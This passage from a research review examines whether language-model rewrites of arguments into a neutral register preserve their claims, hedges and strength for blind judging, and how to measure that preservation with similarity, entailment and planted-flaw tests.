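Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 raised the acceptance rate from 37% to 93% and cut similarity by more than half. Human annotators ranked the model that ignored similarity first in 45% of cases and the most faithful model first in 0.4%, although their guidelines listed preserving the meaning as one mark of a good rewrite.

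This ranking is a poor guide for blind judging. The annotators acted as debate moderators and chose the rewrite better suited to a debate. A moderator can reasonably accept some loss of meaning for the sake of civility, but a judge comparing arguments needs the original reasons, even if they are unpleasant. The annotators also agreed with each other only moderately (a correlation of 0.31).

### When the rewrite changes sides

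Some annotators complained that the preferred model had flipped or neutralised an argument's stance. Ziegenbein and colleagues call these cases rare but give no count. Sometimes the model changed a single word, such as "not" to "is", and sometimes it added counterarguments and concluded that different points of view matter. These changes were especially likely in short arguments.

Some of the published rewrites change the author's position. One author argued that women who become pregnant through rape should give the child up for adoption, because the child is not to blame. The model with a weight of 0.6 replaced this with the opposing view, that every woman has the right to decide for herself. The model with a weight of 1 rewrote it as a recommendation to decide in consultation with medical professionals. Another author preferred television to books because television has live news, and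 the 0.6 model produced an argument for computers over television.

The definition of appropriateness may be partly responsible. It includes a lack of openness to other people's arguments as a flaw, so a model can raise its score by making a one-sided text sound balanced. This conflicts with neutral rewriting, which should preserve each author's position. Training a rewriter for blind judging would require a classifier that penalises emotive wording but not firm conclusions.

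Weighting similarity more heavily isn't enough to solve the problem. One author demanded a war crimes trial for "some dumb Texan", meaning George W. Bush. The model with a weight of 0.4 kept both the demand and the insult. The model with a weight of 1 removed both, leaving only general remarks about international cooperation and justice. A good neutral rewrite would have kept the demand and replaced the insult with Bush's name.

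### Rewarding separate edits

The 2026 successor tries to avoid this trade-off by scoring each edit as well as the finished argument. Ziegenbein and colleagues noticed that when models rewrite a text, they often scatter changes that depend on each other, so an author can't accept one without the rest. People tend to make self-contained edits. The new method therefore gives each edit three tests:

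- The edited sentence must be similar enough in meaning to the original, with a cut-off based on human edits.
- The edit must not make the sentence less fluent.
- The pattern of deleted, added and replaced words must resemble the patterns in human editing.

Half the reward is the share of edits that pass all three tests. The other half is the appropriateness of the argument after the program applies only the passing edits. The model therefore can't earn the second half by replacing the whole argument with something polite, because the program discards edits that change the meaning too much.

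The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and compared it with the 2024 rewriters on the same 225 arguments. About 67% of its edits passed all three tests, compared with 54% before training and 48% for the best 2024 rewriter. However, the classifier classified only 42% of the trained model's edited arguments as appropriate, compared with 72% for the 2024 model that ignored similarity (the 2026 study recalculated the older models' scores). GPT-5, prompted but not specially trained, scored 62% on both measures, so special training may matter less when the rewriter is a stronger model.

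Human raters gave the new model's edits 4.41 out of 5 for preserving meaning, compared with 4.29 for the untrained Llama model and 3.13 for the 2024 model with equal weights. Most of the improvement over the older system was therefore present before training. High similarity scores don't guarantee that an edit keeps the original level of confidence. One of the new model's worse edits changed a claim that some children "don't understand anything" except physical education into an ungrammatical sentence saying they "may not understand the value of" something.

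The researchers then fed the model its own output for a total of 11 rounds. The share of appropriate arguments rose from 42% to 66%, but similarity to the original fell from 0.74 to 0.50. The share of individual edits that passed the similarity test fell only from 92% to 85%. The test compared each edited sentence with the previous round's version, so small changes could add up without any single edit failing. A protocol that allows several rounds should compare the final text with the original argument.

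Evaluators again preferred the more heavily edited version, ranking the 11th-round text first among four versions in 82% of comparisons. They ranked the equal-weight model from 2024 last 72% of the time, even though its rewrites had drifted slightly further from the originals, so they weren't simply favoring unfaithful rewrites.

### Summarising before neutralising

A rewriter can also shorten an argument before changing its tone. Ziegenbein, Syed and colleagues developed this two-step method in *Objective Argument Summarization in Search* for search engines that find arguments on controversial topics. These engines show a snippet from each result, and many snippets contain abuse or miss the main point.

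1. A summariser reduces the argument to its main claim and supporting evidence. The best of the three summarisers was a model trained on news articles, which produced summaries between 25% and 35% of the original length.
2. A neutraliser rewrites the summary. This was Alpaca again, with training that rewarded appropriateness alone. Its output had to stay between 50% and 150% of the length of its input.

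Five evaluators compared these "objective snippets" with summaries that had gone through only the first step. In 89% of comparisons (438 of 495), they were more likely to click on the neutralised version. Similarity to the source argument fell from 0.35 to 0.11. The evaluators saw the topic but not the original argument, so they could not tell what the snippet had changed. Their preference is good evidence that people like reading neutral snippets, but it doesn't show whether the snippets are accurate.

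One published example contains a clear error. The original author warns someone being sued over a debt that ignoring the court order could cost them a large part of their pay. In the snippet, this becomes a warning that they may face additional fees and charges. A reader deciding whether to hire a lawyer would get a milder warning about a different consequence.

Summarising is riskier for blind judging than for search, because a search user can click through to the full argument, while the judge sees only the rewrite. Summarising also involves choosing which reasons are important enough to keep, which is part of the judge's job. Very long arguments may still need summarising, but then it is safer to list every distinct reason first and cut repetition before cutting reasons.

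### Choices a protocol must fix

Anyone who rewrites arguments for a judge should make several decisions before seeing the texts. Otherwise, they may decide differently for each side.

People do not always preserve an argument's meaning better than models do. In the 2024 study, the hired writers scored 3.48 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, while Alpaca with a simple prompt scored 4.17. However, those writers were trying to make arguments appropriate and might have stayed closer to the text under different instructions. The same rewriter, whether a person or a model, should handle both arguments under the same instructions, because two rewriters with different habits would be a source of differential error.

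The rewriter can work on both texts together or on each one separately. Seeing both makes it easier to use the same terms, such as "presumed consent" in both texts instead of "the opt-out system" in one. But it also lets the rewriter sharpen one argument into a reply to the other, or move a point from one text to the other. None of these studies compares the two approaches. A reasonable compromise is to agree on a short list of shared terms and then rewrite each argument in a separate session.

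A rewriter who knows who wrote each argument may treat gaps in a famous author's argument more charitably than gaps in a stranger's. If the rewriter needs context to interpret a polite hedge, the protocol can include the writer's and addressee's roles but not their names. The rewriter should then leave those roles out of the text unless the argument depends on them.

Under the 50% to 150% length rule from the snippet study, two 200-word arguments could come out at 100 and 300 words, and some judges would respond to the difference. A narrower range, such as 90% to 110%, would prevent this but might force the rewriter to pad a text after removing its insults. Limits on each sentence are worse for arguments, because a claim with two conditions may not fit into 18 words. The best approach is probably to set a range for the whole text and let the rewriter go below it if it has cut only rhetoric.

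Finally, the protocol should say whether authors may correct the rewrite. Ziegenbein and colleagues (2026) recommend letting authors accept, reject or modify each suggested edit, and the snippet study calls for research that involves the original authors. Authors are well placed to notice a missing reason or a misread joke, but they may also restore rhetoric or improve the argument. One solution is to let authors point out errors and have the rewriter correct them, using only what the original text supports. If only one of the two authors is available, that author should not have this right unless an independent reader checks the absent author's text with equal care.

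## Does the content survive?

Authors are often unavailable to check a rewrite of their argument, so someone else has to judge whether it preserves their claims. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of what language models do to argumentative prose. It compared models' revisions of student essays with the students' own revisions. The models changed the essays far more, and some of their changes altered the students' claims. But none of the models was asked to use a neutral register, so the results may not fully apply to neutral rewriting.

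### Editing 86 student essays

In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, 86 university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars that could have run as an opinion piece in a local newspaper. An expert gave each student feedback on wording, claims and evidence, and the students revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with five kinds of instruction:

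- General: revise the essay.
- Minimal: rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count.
- Grammar: revise the essay for grammar.
- Completion: treat the draft as a first paragraph and finish the essay.
- Expansion: expand on the ideas with more detail and depth.

The researchers describe the minimal instruction as allowing only necessary corrections, but the prompt they print doesn't include that limit, so a model could have reworded every sentence and still followed the prompt.

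The researchers measured the changes by computing an embedding of each text, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in one direction, and into a region that contained none of the students' essays.

The distance depended heavily on the instruction. Without the expert's feedback, the minimal instruction moved the essays by 0.347 for Gemini and 0.240 for GPT-5 mini, while the grammar instruction moved them by 0.039 and 0.051. These distances have no natural unit and are comparable only within one embedding model. Feedback made grammar edits less faithful. On a second embedding model, it raised the distance from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini, probably because the feedback listed reasons to change the content.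 A neutral rewriter should therefore get a narrow task and no commentary on the argument's quality.

The shared direction is less worrying for neutral rewriting than for writing assistance, because embeddings reflect style as well as content, and a neutral rewriter is supposed to move every argument towards the same style. The students' revisions are also an imperfect comparison, since students are free to change their minds about their own essays, while a rewriter has to preserve the author's position.

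The change in emotional language matters more. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words that a standard dictionary associates with particular emotions. Under the general instruction, the models increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, while the students' own revisions changed most categories by less than 5%. Counting words doesn't distinguish an emotive use of "danger" from a plain report of danger, but these results give no reason to expect a model to write calmly unless asked.

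The models also cut pronouns by 31% to 56% under the minimal instruction, which the researchers read as a move away from first-person writing. That suits the neutral register, but if an author's evidence is her own experience, a rewriter who removes "I" could easily remove the evidence too.

### What happened to the claims

One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Under the grammar instruction, Claude changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, so the reason now counts against it. Claude also deleted "perhaps" and added a claim that the tension would last until production costs fell. A judge who read this version would mark the student down for a contradiction that Claude had introduced.

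GPT-5 mini's edits of an essay by a sceptical student contain less obvious changes:

| Student's draft | Minimal instruction | Grammar instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests are "proving" that the danger exceeds the convenience | Early results "suggest" that the convenience "may not" outweigh the risks | Trials "suggest" that the danger "may" exceed the convenience |
| Car accidents cause "a large portion of deaths" in the United States | Car accidents claim "many lives" | Mentions only "the existing rate of car accidents" |
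| Self-driving cars "will be" more of a hindrance than a help | They "present serious trade-offs" | They "are likely to be" more of a hindrance "in the near term" |
| Society should improve ordinary cars and driver education | Same recommendation | Same recommendation, plus continued testing of self-driving cars |

The student also saw the expert's feedback and kept the first three statements in the revised draft, so the feedback probably didn't require changing them. Every change in those rows makes the student's position more moderate. The change in the second row also corrects a false claim, since car accidents cause between one and two percent of American deaths. A judge should have been able to hold that claim against the student, as with Ruth's "every day".

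Models can also drop objections an author concedes. Another student supported self-driving cars but first listed four points against them: they don't eliminate accidents, people would need time to learn the technology, other industries would lose money, and the cars can't handle every decision. GPT-5 mini's general revision reduced the list to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. A judge who gives credit for addressing objections would give this student less credit than the draft deserved.

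Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models often changed a student's conclusion and that the essays drifted towards support for self-driving cars, but they give only selected examples and no count. The sceptical student's essay remained opposed to self-driving cars under all five instructions, though more mildly. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary editing prompts, including those that mention only grammar, can change claims, but it doesn't show how often. All three models were also among their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, and no prompt included an instruction to preserve the claims.

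### Writing with a model is a different case

The same paper reports a separate study in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked without a model, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. People who let the model write much of their text were 68.9% more likely than those who worked without one to produce an essay that a GPT-4o classifier labeled as taking neither side.

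The heavy users had no finished argument for the model to preserve, so this result is not evidence that paraphrasing neutralises an author's stance. They also chose how much to rely on the model, and people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. Participants who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people who had no access to it. The flips that Ziegenbein and colleagues found in their trained models are more relevant evidence that a rewriter can change an existing stance.

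### Hedges and other small words

In the self-driving car essays, Claude removed a hedge and GPT-5 mini added several. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) provides larger counts. It tested whether models answer questions less accurately when the same text appears in a different writing style. Models rewrote reading-comprehension passages in the voices of many invented characters and, for comparison, in standard American English.

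The standard English versions averaged 1.06 hedging words per passage, such as "may" or "roughly", 42% fewer than the 1.83 in the originals. But the passages also shrank by roughly half, from an average of about five paragraphs of 95 words to about four of 62, so hedges per word stayed about the same. This suggests that a rewriter with no instruction about hedges loses them mainly by shortening the text. A prompt that forbids hedges causes far greater losses, as when GPT-4o removed nearly all of them from peer reviews.

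Counts like these can't show whether a hedge stayed with its claim, because a rewriter could move "probably" from a conclusion to a premise without changing the total. Most of the passages also weren't arguments. Neither study counted quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some") or causal claims separately, so the evidence on those is individual cases, such as the change from "large portion of deaths" to "many lives".

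### Ways to measure preservation

The simplest measure is word overlap. One version divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both texts, which gives 1 for identical wording and 0 for no words in common. The table gives scores for three rewrites of an invented sentence, "Presumed consent would probably not reduce public trust in doctors."

| Rewrite | Effect on content | Word overlap |
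| --- | --- | --- |
| Presumed consent would not reduce public trust in doctors. | Claims certainty | 0.95 |
| Presumed consent would probably reduce public trust in doctors. | Reverses the claim | 0.95 |
| Under an opt-out system, people would likely trust doctors at least as much as now. | Keeps the claim | 0.24 |

The first two rewrites share nine words with the ten-word original, so each scores 18/19. The faithful rewrite shares only three. The problem is worse in longer texts, because dropping one "not" from 200 words barely changes the score.

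Embedding similarity handles synonyms better than word overlap does, so it would probably give the third rewrite a higher score. It still gives one score for a whole sentence or text, and a small word may have little effect on that score.

Entailment is a stricter test. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. Like Frege's test, it has to hold in both directions. The rewrite must entail everything in the original, and the original must entail everything in the rewrite. A rewrite that drops "probably" meets the first condition but fails the second, because something probable may still be false. A rewrite that adds a hedge fails the first condition but meets the second.

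A claim checklist applies the same idea by hand. Before rewriting, someone lists each claim in the original, including its hedges and quantifiers, and afterwards looks for each one in the rewrite. This is slow, but it shows which claims are missing.

Human raters can also directly score how well a rewrite preserves meaning, as in the studies by Ziegenbein and colleagues, but averages can hide rare but serious errors. If 19 rewrites score 4.6 out of 5 and one scores 1 because it reverses its author's stance, the average is still 4.42. Anyone who uses ratings to approve a rewriter should therefore check the lowest scores too.

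### Testing the measures

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, compared eight automatic measures with human ratings of content preservation. They first used existing collections of model rewrites, where most measures did reasonably well. They suspected this was partly luck, because the rewrites in those collections that kept the content also tended to resemble the original.

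They therefore built a test set of 500 rewrites in which resemblance to the source was misleading. For each source sentence, one rewrite kept the content but greatly changed the style. The other stayed close to the original wording but contained a planted error, such as a swapped name, a missing detail or an invented fact. In one faulty rewrite, the president of China lunches with the Brazilian first lady instead of the Brazilian president. Three people rated every rewrite.

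The table shows how closely seven of the measures followed the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

| Measure | What it compares | Existing model rewrites | Planted errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine similarity | Sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | Representations of words in context | 0.69 | 0.11 |
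| BLEURT | Both texts, using a trained scoring model | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| QuestEval | Answers to automatically generated questions | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood method (8B model) | Probability of each word in the rewrite | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted | Both texts, given the intended style | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Pauli and colleagues conclude that a measure of content preservation must account for the intended style change. They got the best results by giving a large model the original, the rewrite and the target style, and asking for a score from 1 to 5. Mukherjee (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, also found that evaluation by language models and newer measures was more informative than established measures.

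The planted errors are a deliberately hard test, so the last column exaggerates how badly similarity measures do on average. That column is still the better guide for neutral rewriting, which is meant to change the style a lot and where the worst mistakes can be a single word. BERTScore's 0.11 is especially worrying because Ziegenbein and colleagues used this kind of similarity in the reward for their 2024 rewriters. On the arguments from that study, BERTScore matched human ratings of the models' rewrites slightly better than Llama did (0.70 to 0.62), but Llama did better on rewrites by people (0.67 to 0.47).

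Pauli and colleagues also propose the likelihood method in the table, which needs only a small model. The model reads the original and estimates the probability of each word in the rewrite under three instructions: rewrite in the target style, paraphrase, and repeat. The score is

C = (1/n) × Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

where n is the number of words or word fragments in the rewrite. Taking the largest of the three probabilities means that a word counts against the rewrite only if none of the instructions explains it. Suppose three words have best probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The score is about −0.23. If the third word is an invented fact with a probability of 0.01, the score falls to about −1.64. The method seems better suited to additions than to omissions, because a deleted "probably" has no probability of its own and can only make the next word slightly less expected.

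Telling the checking model that the rewrite was meant to be neutral could lead it to treat "probably" as part of the old style and excuse its loss. The prompt should therefore define the neutral register and specify that hedges, quantifiers and links between reasons are content. Pauli and colleagues did not test neutral rewriting, but removing toxic language is one of the closest of their six tasks, and the prompted Llama did worst on it, at 0.72.

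### A check with two models

Truong and colleagues checked whether each rewritten passage still contained the answers to its questions. They gave a model the passage, a question and the correct answer, and asked whether the passage entailed the answer. They kept a rewrite if at least 75% of its answers passed.

To choose the checkers, the researchers altered 77 answers by adding "not", reversing statements, changing details such as numbers and places, or swapping names and dates. Qwen3-32B accepted none of the false answers, while Gemma-3-27B accepted 13% of them. None of the models they tried rejected a correct answer. Qwen3-32B's zero errors in 77 trials is a good result, but its true error rate could still be nearly 4%.

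Both models then checked the rewrites and agreed about 85% of the time. To test their conclusions, the researchers added a quarter, half, three quarters and finally all of the disputed cases to the agreed ones. They recalculated the results each time, and the main findings held.

This is a workable safeguard for arguments, but it needs several changes. A threshold of 75% would allow an argument with eight claims to lose two. The check also notices only what someone asks about. In one published rewrite, a neighbour's daughter who bought her house "last October" bought it "a while back", and only a question about the date would reveal the difference. It also runs in one direction, from the rewrite to the expected answers, so it can miss both invented claims and claims that have become too confident. An adapted version could work like this:

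1. Before the rewriting, list the original's claims with their hedges and quantifiers. Add an item for each link, such as "Martin infers the loss of trust from the lack of consent".
2. Ask two models whether the rewrite entails each item.
3. List the rewrite's claims and links in the same way, and ask both models whether the original entails each one.
4. Return any item that both models reject to the rewriter, and send disagreements to a person.

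The model that did the rewriting should not be one of the checkers, because it might misread the same sentence twice. The checkers also need to be tested on altered hedges, since none of the 77 alterations changed a word like "probably". Someone judging two arguments has to repair a rewrite that fails, rather than discard it as Truong and colleagues could.

### Which content is most at risk

None of these studies counted losses by type across a set of arguments, so any ranking is a judgement from the cases. Degrees of confidence seem most likely to change. Claude and GPT-5 mini both shifted them when editing, in either direction, and the words that express them are easy to cut. Concessions and specific details are probably the next most likely to be lost, especially when the rewrite is shorter than the original. Complete reversals seem rarer but do the most damage.

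| Change | Example | Check most likely to catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim becomes more certain | "perhaps" disappears | Does the original entail the rewrite? |
| Claim becomes less certain | "proving" becomes "suggest" | Does the rewrite entail the original? |
| Quantity becomes vague | "last October" becomes "a while back" | Checklist with an item for each figure, date and quantifier |
| Concession disappears | Four objections become "imperfect" | Does the rewrite entail the original? |
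| New claim appears | Continued testing of self-driving cars | Does the original entail the rewrite? |
| Claim or comparison reverses | "not" disappears, or costs and benefits swap places | Entailment in either direction |
| Link between reasons disappears | "therefore" becomes "also" | Checklist with an item for each link |

Similarity scores can still identify a rewrite that has replaced the whole argument, but a high score doesn't justify skipping the other checks. The links between claims need the most human attention, because every claim can pass in both directions even when the rewrite no longer shows which claims support which.

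## Does the strength of the argument survive?

A rewrite can keep every claim in an argument and still change how well the reasons support the conclusion. In an invented example, a resident writes to her town council:

> The library should open on Sundays. It had 900 Sunday visits during last month's trial, so Sunday opening attracts new readers. Above all, many workers at the fish plant have no other day off. The café would also sell more coffee.

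The resident's second sentence has a gap, because the 900 visitors might otherwise have come on a Saturday. A rewriter could close the gap by adding that most of them had never used the library before. The rewrite would keep all her claims, but the judge would see a good inference where the resident wrote a doubtful one.

A rewriter could also strengthen the argument without adding evidence, by weakening its conclusion to say that Sunday opening "may attract" new readers. The same 900 visits support this claim fairly well, because a more modest conclusion needs less support. GPT-5 mini may therefore have improved some of the reasoning in the student essays on self-driving cars when it moderated their claims.

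Emphasis is easier to lose. The resident writes "above all" to show the council which reason matters most, and "also" to mark the coffee as an extra. If the rewriter gives each reason a similar sentence of its own, a judge who finds the coffee trivial may mark down the whole case, even though the resident hardly relied on the coffee.

*CLEAR* found changes of this kind when it asked models to improve arguments. In student essays, a version of Llama 3.1 merged sentences more often than it made any other change, averaging about three to eight merges per text. The models also left the longer texts with fewer levels of main and supporting points. Merging two separate reasons into one sentence can suggest that the conclusion needs both. Ratings for persuasiveness and coherence rose overall, but the raters were language models. A neutral rewriter has different instructions, but its prompt should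 probably still explicitly forbid improvements.

### Which qualities should change?

In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (2017), Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues surveyed theories of what makes an argument good and divided quality into three parts. Their scheme is the one researchers most commonly adopt, according to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025).

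- Logical quality, or cogency, requires acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it.
- Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is success in persuading the target audience.
- Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is how well the argument helps to resolve the disagreement in a way the audience can accept.

Wachsmuth and colleagues left "strength" out of the scheme because theorists sometimes use the word to mean persuasiveness. Strength, as distinct from persuasiveness, is closest to cogency. Neutral rewriting should therefore leave logical quality unchanged but change much of the rhetorical quality. The table applies this to the scheme's 11 narrower qualities.

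| Part | Quality | Under neutral rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical | Premises are worth believing | Should stay the same |
| Logical | Premises bear on the conclusion | Should stay the same |
| Logical | Premises give enough support | Should stay the same |
| Rhetorical | Author seems credible | Should no longer depend on manner |
| Rhetorical | Text arouses helpful emotions | Should fall, except where the facts arouse them |
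| Rhetorical | Style suits the issue and audience | Should become the same for both texts |
| Rhetorical | Language is clear | May improve, if errors of reasoning remain |
| Rhetorical | Points come in a good order | Should mostly stay the same |
| Dialectical | Audience accepts the arguments and their wording | May change with the wording |
| Dialectical | Text helps to settle the issue | Should stay the same |
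| Dialectical | Text answers foreseeable objections | Should stay the same |

Clarity is the difficult case. Wachsmuth and colleagues list it under rhetoric but also treat it as a precondition of good logic, because vague language can cause fallacies. Suppose the resident had written, "The library is free, so opening it on Sundays will cost nothing." She has confused free entry with free operation. An acceptable rewrite is "The library does not charge visitors, so opening it on Sundays will cost nothing," which is clearer and exposes the mistake. "The library does not charge visitors, so visiting on Sundays will cost them nothing" is also clearer, but it is unacceptable because it corrects the mistake by changing the conclusion.

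Adding a reply to an objection would help most authors considerably. Three experts scored 304 arguments from an online debate portal on how well they answered foreseeable objections, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). By majority, 231 arguments scored 1 and only one scored 3.

The same scores show why it would be hard to confirm that a rewrite changed only the rhetoric. Cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This may be because sound arguments persuade people, or because even experts have trouble rating the two separately. If experts do have that trouble, removing an argument's rhetorical appeal could lower its cogency ratings even when its logic hasn't changed. The three experts also agreed on the cogency score for only 40% of the arguments.

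### How a repaired gap can reverse the verdict

Suppose argument A deserves 6 points and gains 2 from its style, while B deserves 7 and gains nothing. A's conclusion depends on an unstated premise, and stating it would add 1.5 points.

| What the judge reads | A's score | B's score | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The originals | 8 | 7 | A |
| Faithful neutral rewrites | 6 | 7 | B |
| Neutral rewrites with A's gap repaired | 7.5 | 7 | A |

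B deserves to win, but A wins before rewriting. Faithful rewriting corrects the verdict, but repairing A's argument makes A win again. In the score decomposition, the repair is a rewriting error of 1.5 points on A's side alone, and any repair worth more than one point would have reversed the verdict.

Repairs are likely to favour the worse argument even when the rewriter has no preference between the sides. A rewriter who fixes every gap in both texts will make three repairs to an argument with three gaps and none to an argument without any. The resulting error is also harder to notice than the original one, because a judge can see the ornate prose in A's original and try to discount it, but can't tell from the repaired version that a gap was ever there.

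Whether rewriting is worth this risk depends on how much style sways judges in the first place.

### Emotion and convincingness

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, measured how often a change in emotional tone changes people's preference between two arguments. Each of their 250 test instances began with two human-written arguments on the same side of a question, one chosen as emotive and the other as plain. GPT-4o rewrote the emotive argument with less emotion and the plain one with more. Annotators then compared four pairs:

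1. The emotive original and the plain original. This anchor pair gave the starting preference.
2. The emotive argument with its emotion removed, and the plain original.
3. The emotive original, and the plain argument with emotion added.
4. Both rewrites.

Chen and Eger did not ask annotators to compare an argument with its own rewrite, because people shown two nearly identical texts might answer according to their beliefs about whether emotion ought to matter. For each pair, annotators chose the more convincing argument and the one that evoked stronger emotion in them, and they could call a tie. Five annotators, a mix of students and online workers, judged each batch of 20 pairs.

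The instances came from five sources, 50 from each. The table gives the change in an emotion score, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how an argument fared in the emotion comparisons.

| Source | Fall when GPT-4o removed emotion | Rise when GPT-4o added emotion | Effect of emotion on convincingness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK debates on family and animal bills | 0.36 | 0.48 | Helped more often |
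| UK debates on war and migration | 0.36 | 0.32 | Helped more often |
| German debates on war and migration | 0.70 | 0.44 | Helped more often |
| English debate portal | 0.12 | 0.48 | Helped and hurt about equally |
| German arguments about factual statements | 0.08 | 0.68 | Hurt more often (30% to 14%) |

Depending on the source, the ranking stayed the same in roughly 54% to 62% of comparisons. In the parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. Chen and Eger suggest that emotion did badly in the last set because its topics, such as whether sharks can get cancer, call for factual evidence.

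The emotion scores also suggest caution about that set. GPT-4o barely reduced the emotion in the set's emotive arguments but greatly increased it in the plain ones. The 30% figure is therefore mostly evidence about adding emotion, which a neutral rewriter doesn't do. The second pair in the list is the closest to neutral rewriting, because the plain original needs little change. However, the published rates combine that pair with the two in which GPT-4o added emotion.

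GPT-4o also changed some of the evidence. Three online workers rated how similar the content of each of 50 rewrites was to the original, and the average was 4.5 out of 5. A 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in detail, and a 5 meant that only the tone or style differed. The prompt asked for an argument with the same topic and stance and a similar style and length, but it didn't ask for the same reasons.

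In two published examples, rewriting weakened or removed evidence. A British politician said that a Ukrainian association had received "millions in donations", but the unemotional version mentions only "financial contributions", which weakens his evidence for the scale of public support. In the example about sharks, the plain original reports that scientists have found cancer in sharks, which is direct evidence. The emotional version drops this and calls the animals majestic and misunderstood. Chen and Eger present the example as a case where emotion made an argument less convincing, but the missing evidence could have had the same effect.

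The main result concerns how convincing people found the arguments, not whether the arguments were sound, so an annotator fooled by the same fallacy in both versions would count as consistent. A ranking can also stay the same while the gap between the two arguments shrinks. But some of the changed rankings may be noise, because Chen and Eger don't report how often people would change their minds about an unaltered pair. They used only one rewriter, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o since superseded by newer models. Both arguments in each pair also took the same side, whereas a judge often has to choose between opposing ones.

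Even with these limits, two in five rankings changed when the tone changed, so there is probably a tone bias for neutral rewriting to correct. The study doesn't show that GPT-4o's rewrites corrected it, because nobody had established which argument in each pair was better.

Chen and Eger also tested 11 language models as judges. Most were about as consistent as people, but they often disagreed with people about individual pairs. On the English rankings, GPT-4o agreed with people the most, but its F1 score was only 0.49 out of 1. The wording of the instructions affected two of the weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Qwen model. When a sample answer in the prompt mentioned logical fallacies, emotion hurt arguments more often than it helped them. A judge's prompt can therefore bring back a bias about style that rewriting was supposed to make irrelevant.

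### Stories and hedges

A neutral rewriter might remove storytelling and hedging as well as emotion. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) looked at all three in two collections of arguments. One contains about 5,300 arguments of up to 36 words, each rated by 15 to 17 people on whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech. The other contains 11,567 comments from Change My View, an online forum where people ask others to change their opinion and mark the replies that succeed. The ratings are closer to measuring quality, and the marks are closer to measuring persuasion.

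The researchers used trained classifiers to label stories and emotions, and a word list to count hedges. They then estimated how well these features predicted success.

| Feature, taken alone | Rated quality (0 to 1) | Odds of persuading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tells a story | 0.18 lower | 15% higher |
| Each additional hedge | 0.01 lower | 3% higher |

For a comment with an even chance of persuading its reader, five more hedges were associated with a chance of about 54%. Longer comments have room for more hedges and more reasons, so the hedge count may partly reflect length. Quensel and colleagues describe their effects overall as "significant but very small". All the features together explained about 4% of the variation in rated quality. For persuasion, the figure was 1.4% on a similar but not directly comparable measure.

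A feature that explains little of the overall variation can still have a large effect on individual arguments. Only 45 of the short arguments told a story, so storytelling could not explain much of the variation among thousands, but a drop of 0.18 in quality would be serious for an argument that told one. That estimate is also unstable. When Quensel and colleagues included combinations of features in the model, storytelling also had a positive effect on quality.

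The results are correlations across arguments by different people, so they don't show what would happen if a rewriter removed a story or a hedge from one of them. But they suggest that deleting hedges to make a text neutral may also change how people receive it. Quensel and colleagues note that people without formal expertise use personal experience as an alternative kind of evidence, so stories need similar care.

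### A test with planted flaws

Researchers could test directly whether strength survives by planting flaws in a set of arguments. A rewriter would put the arguments into a neutral register, and experts would then try to find the flaws and rank the arguments. No published study seems to have done this for neutral rewriting.

The nearest experiment tested the opposite change. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models add emotion to 200 short arguments, each containing one of five fallacies. Three online workers tried to identify the fallacy in each of the 200 originals and 800 rewrites. Their F1 score was 0.56 out of 1 on the originals and averaged 14.5% lower on the rewrites. Inserting loaded words, one of the three ways the models added emotion, lowered the score to 0.47 although it added the least text. A neutral rewriter removes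 words like these, so it might make flaws easier to find, but the experiment didn't test removal.

In a preliminary check of 200 rewrites, only 89% preserved the fallacious reasoning, even though the models had instructions to preserve it. A neutral rewriter that altered one flaw in nine would be a problem in close contests. The experiment can't settle the question for blind judging, because the readers were not experts and the flaws were not graded by severity. The set also contained no sound arguments, so there is no way to tell whether Chen and colleagues' readers would also have seen fallacies that weren't there.

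*Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a benchmark of fallacious arguments, offers a way to build better materials. Its annotators check that each argument fits a detailed definition of its intended fallacy. The following invented examples show how a rewriter could accidentally repair or remove several common flaws.

| Flaw | Original | Rewrite that loses the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False cause | Crime fell after the library opened on Sundays, so Sunday opening cut crime. | Crime fell after the library opened on Sundays. |
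| False dilemma | We must open on Sundays or close for good. | Sunday opening would help the library survive. |
| Unsupported chain of consequences | If we close on Sundays, the library will inevitably shut. | If we close on Sundays, the library could eventually shut. |
| Personal attack | The treasurer's figures are wrong because he is a fool. | The treasurer's figures are wrong. |

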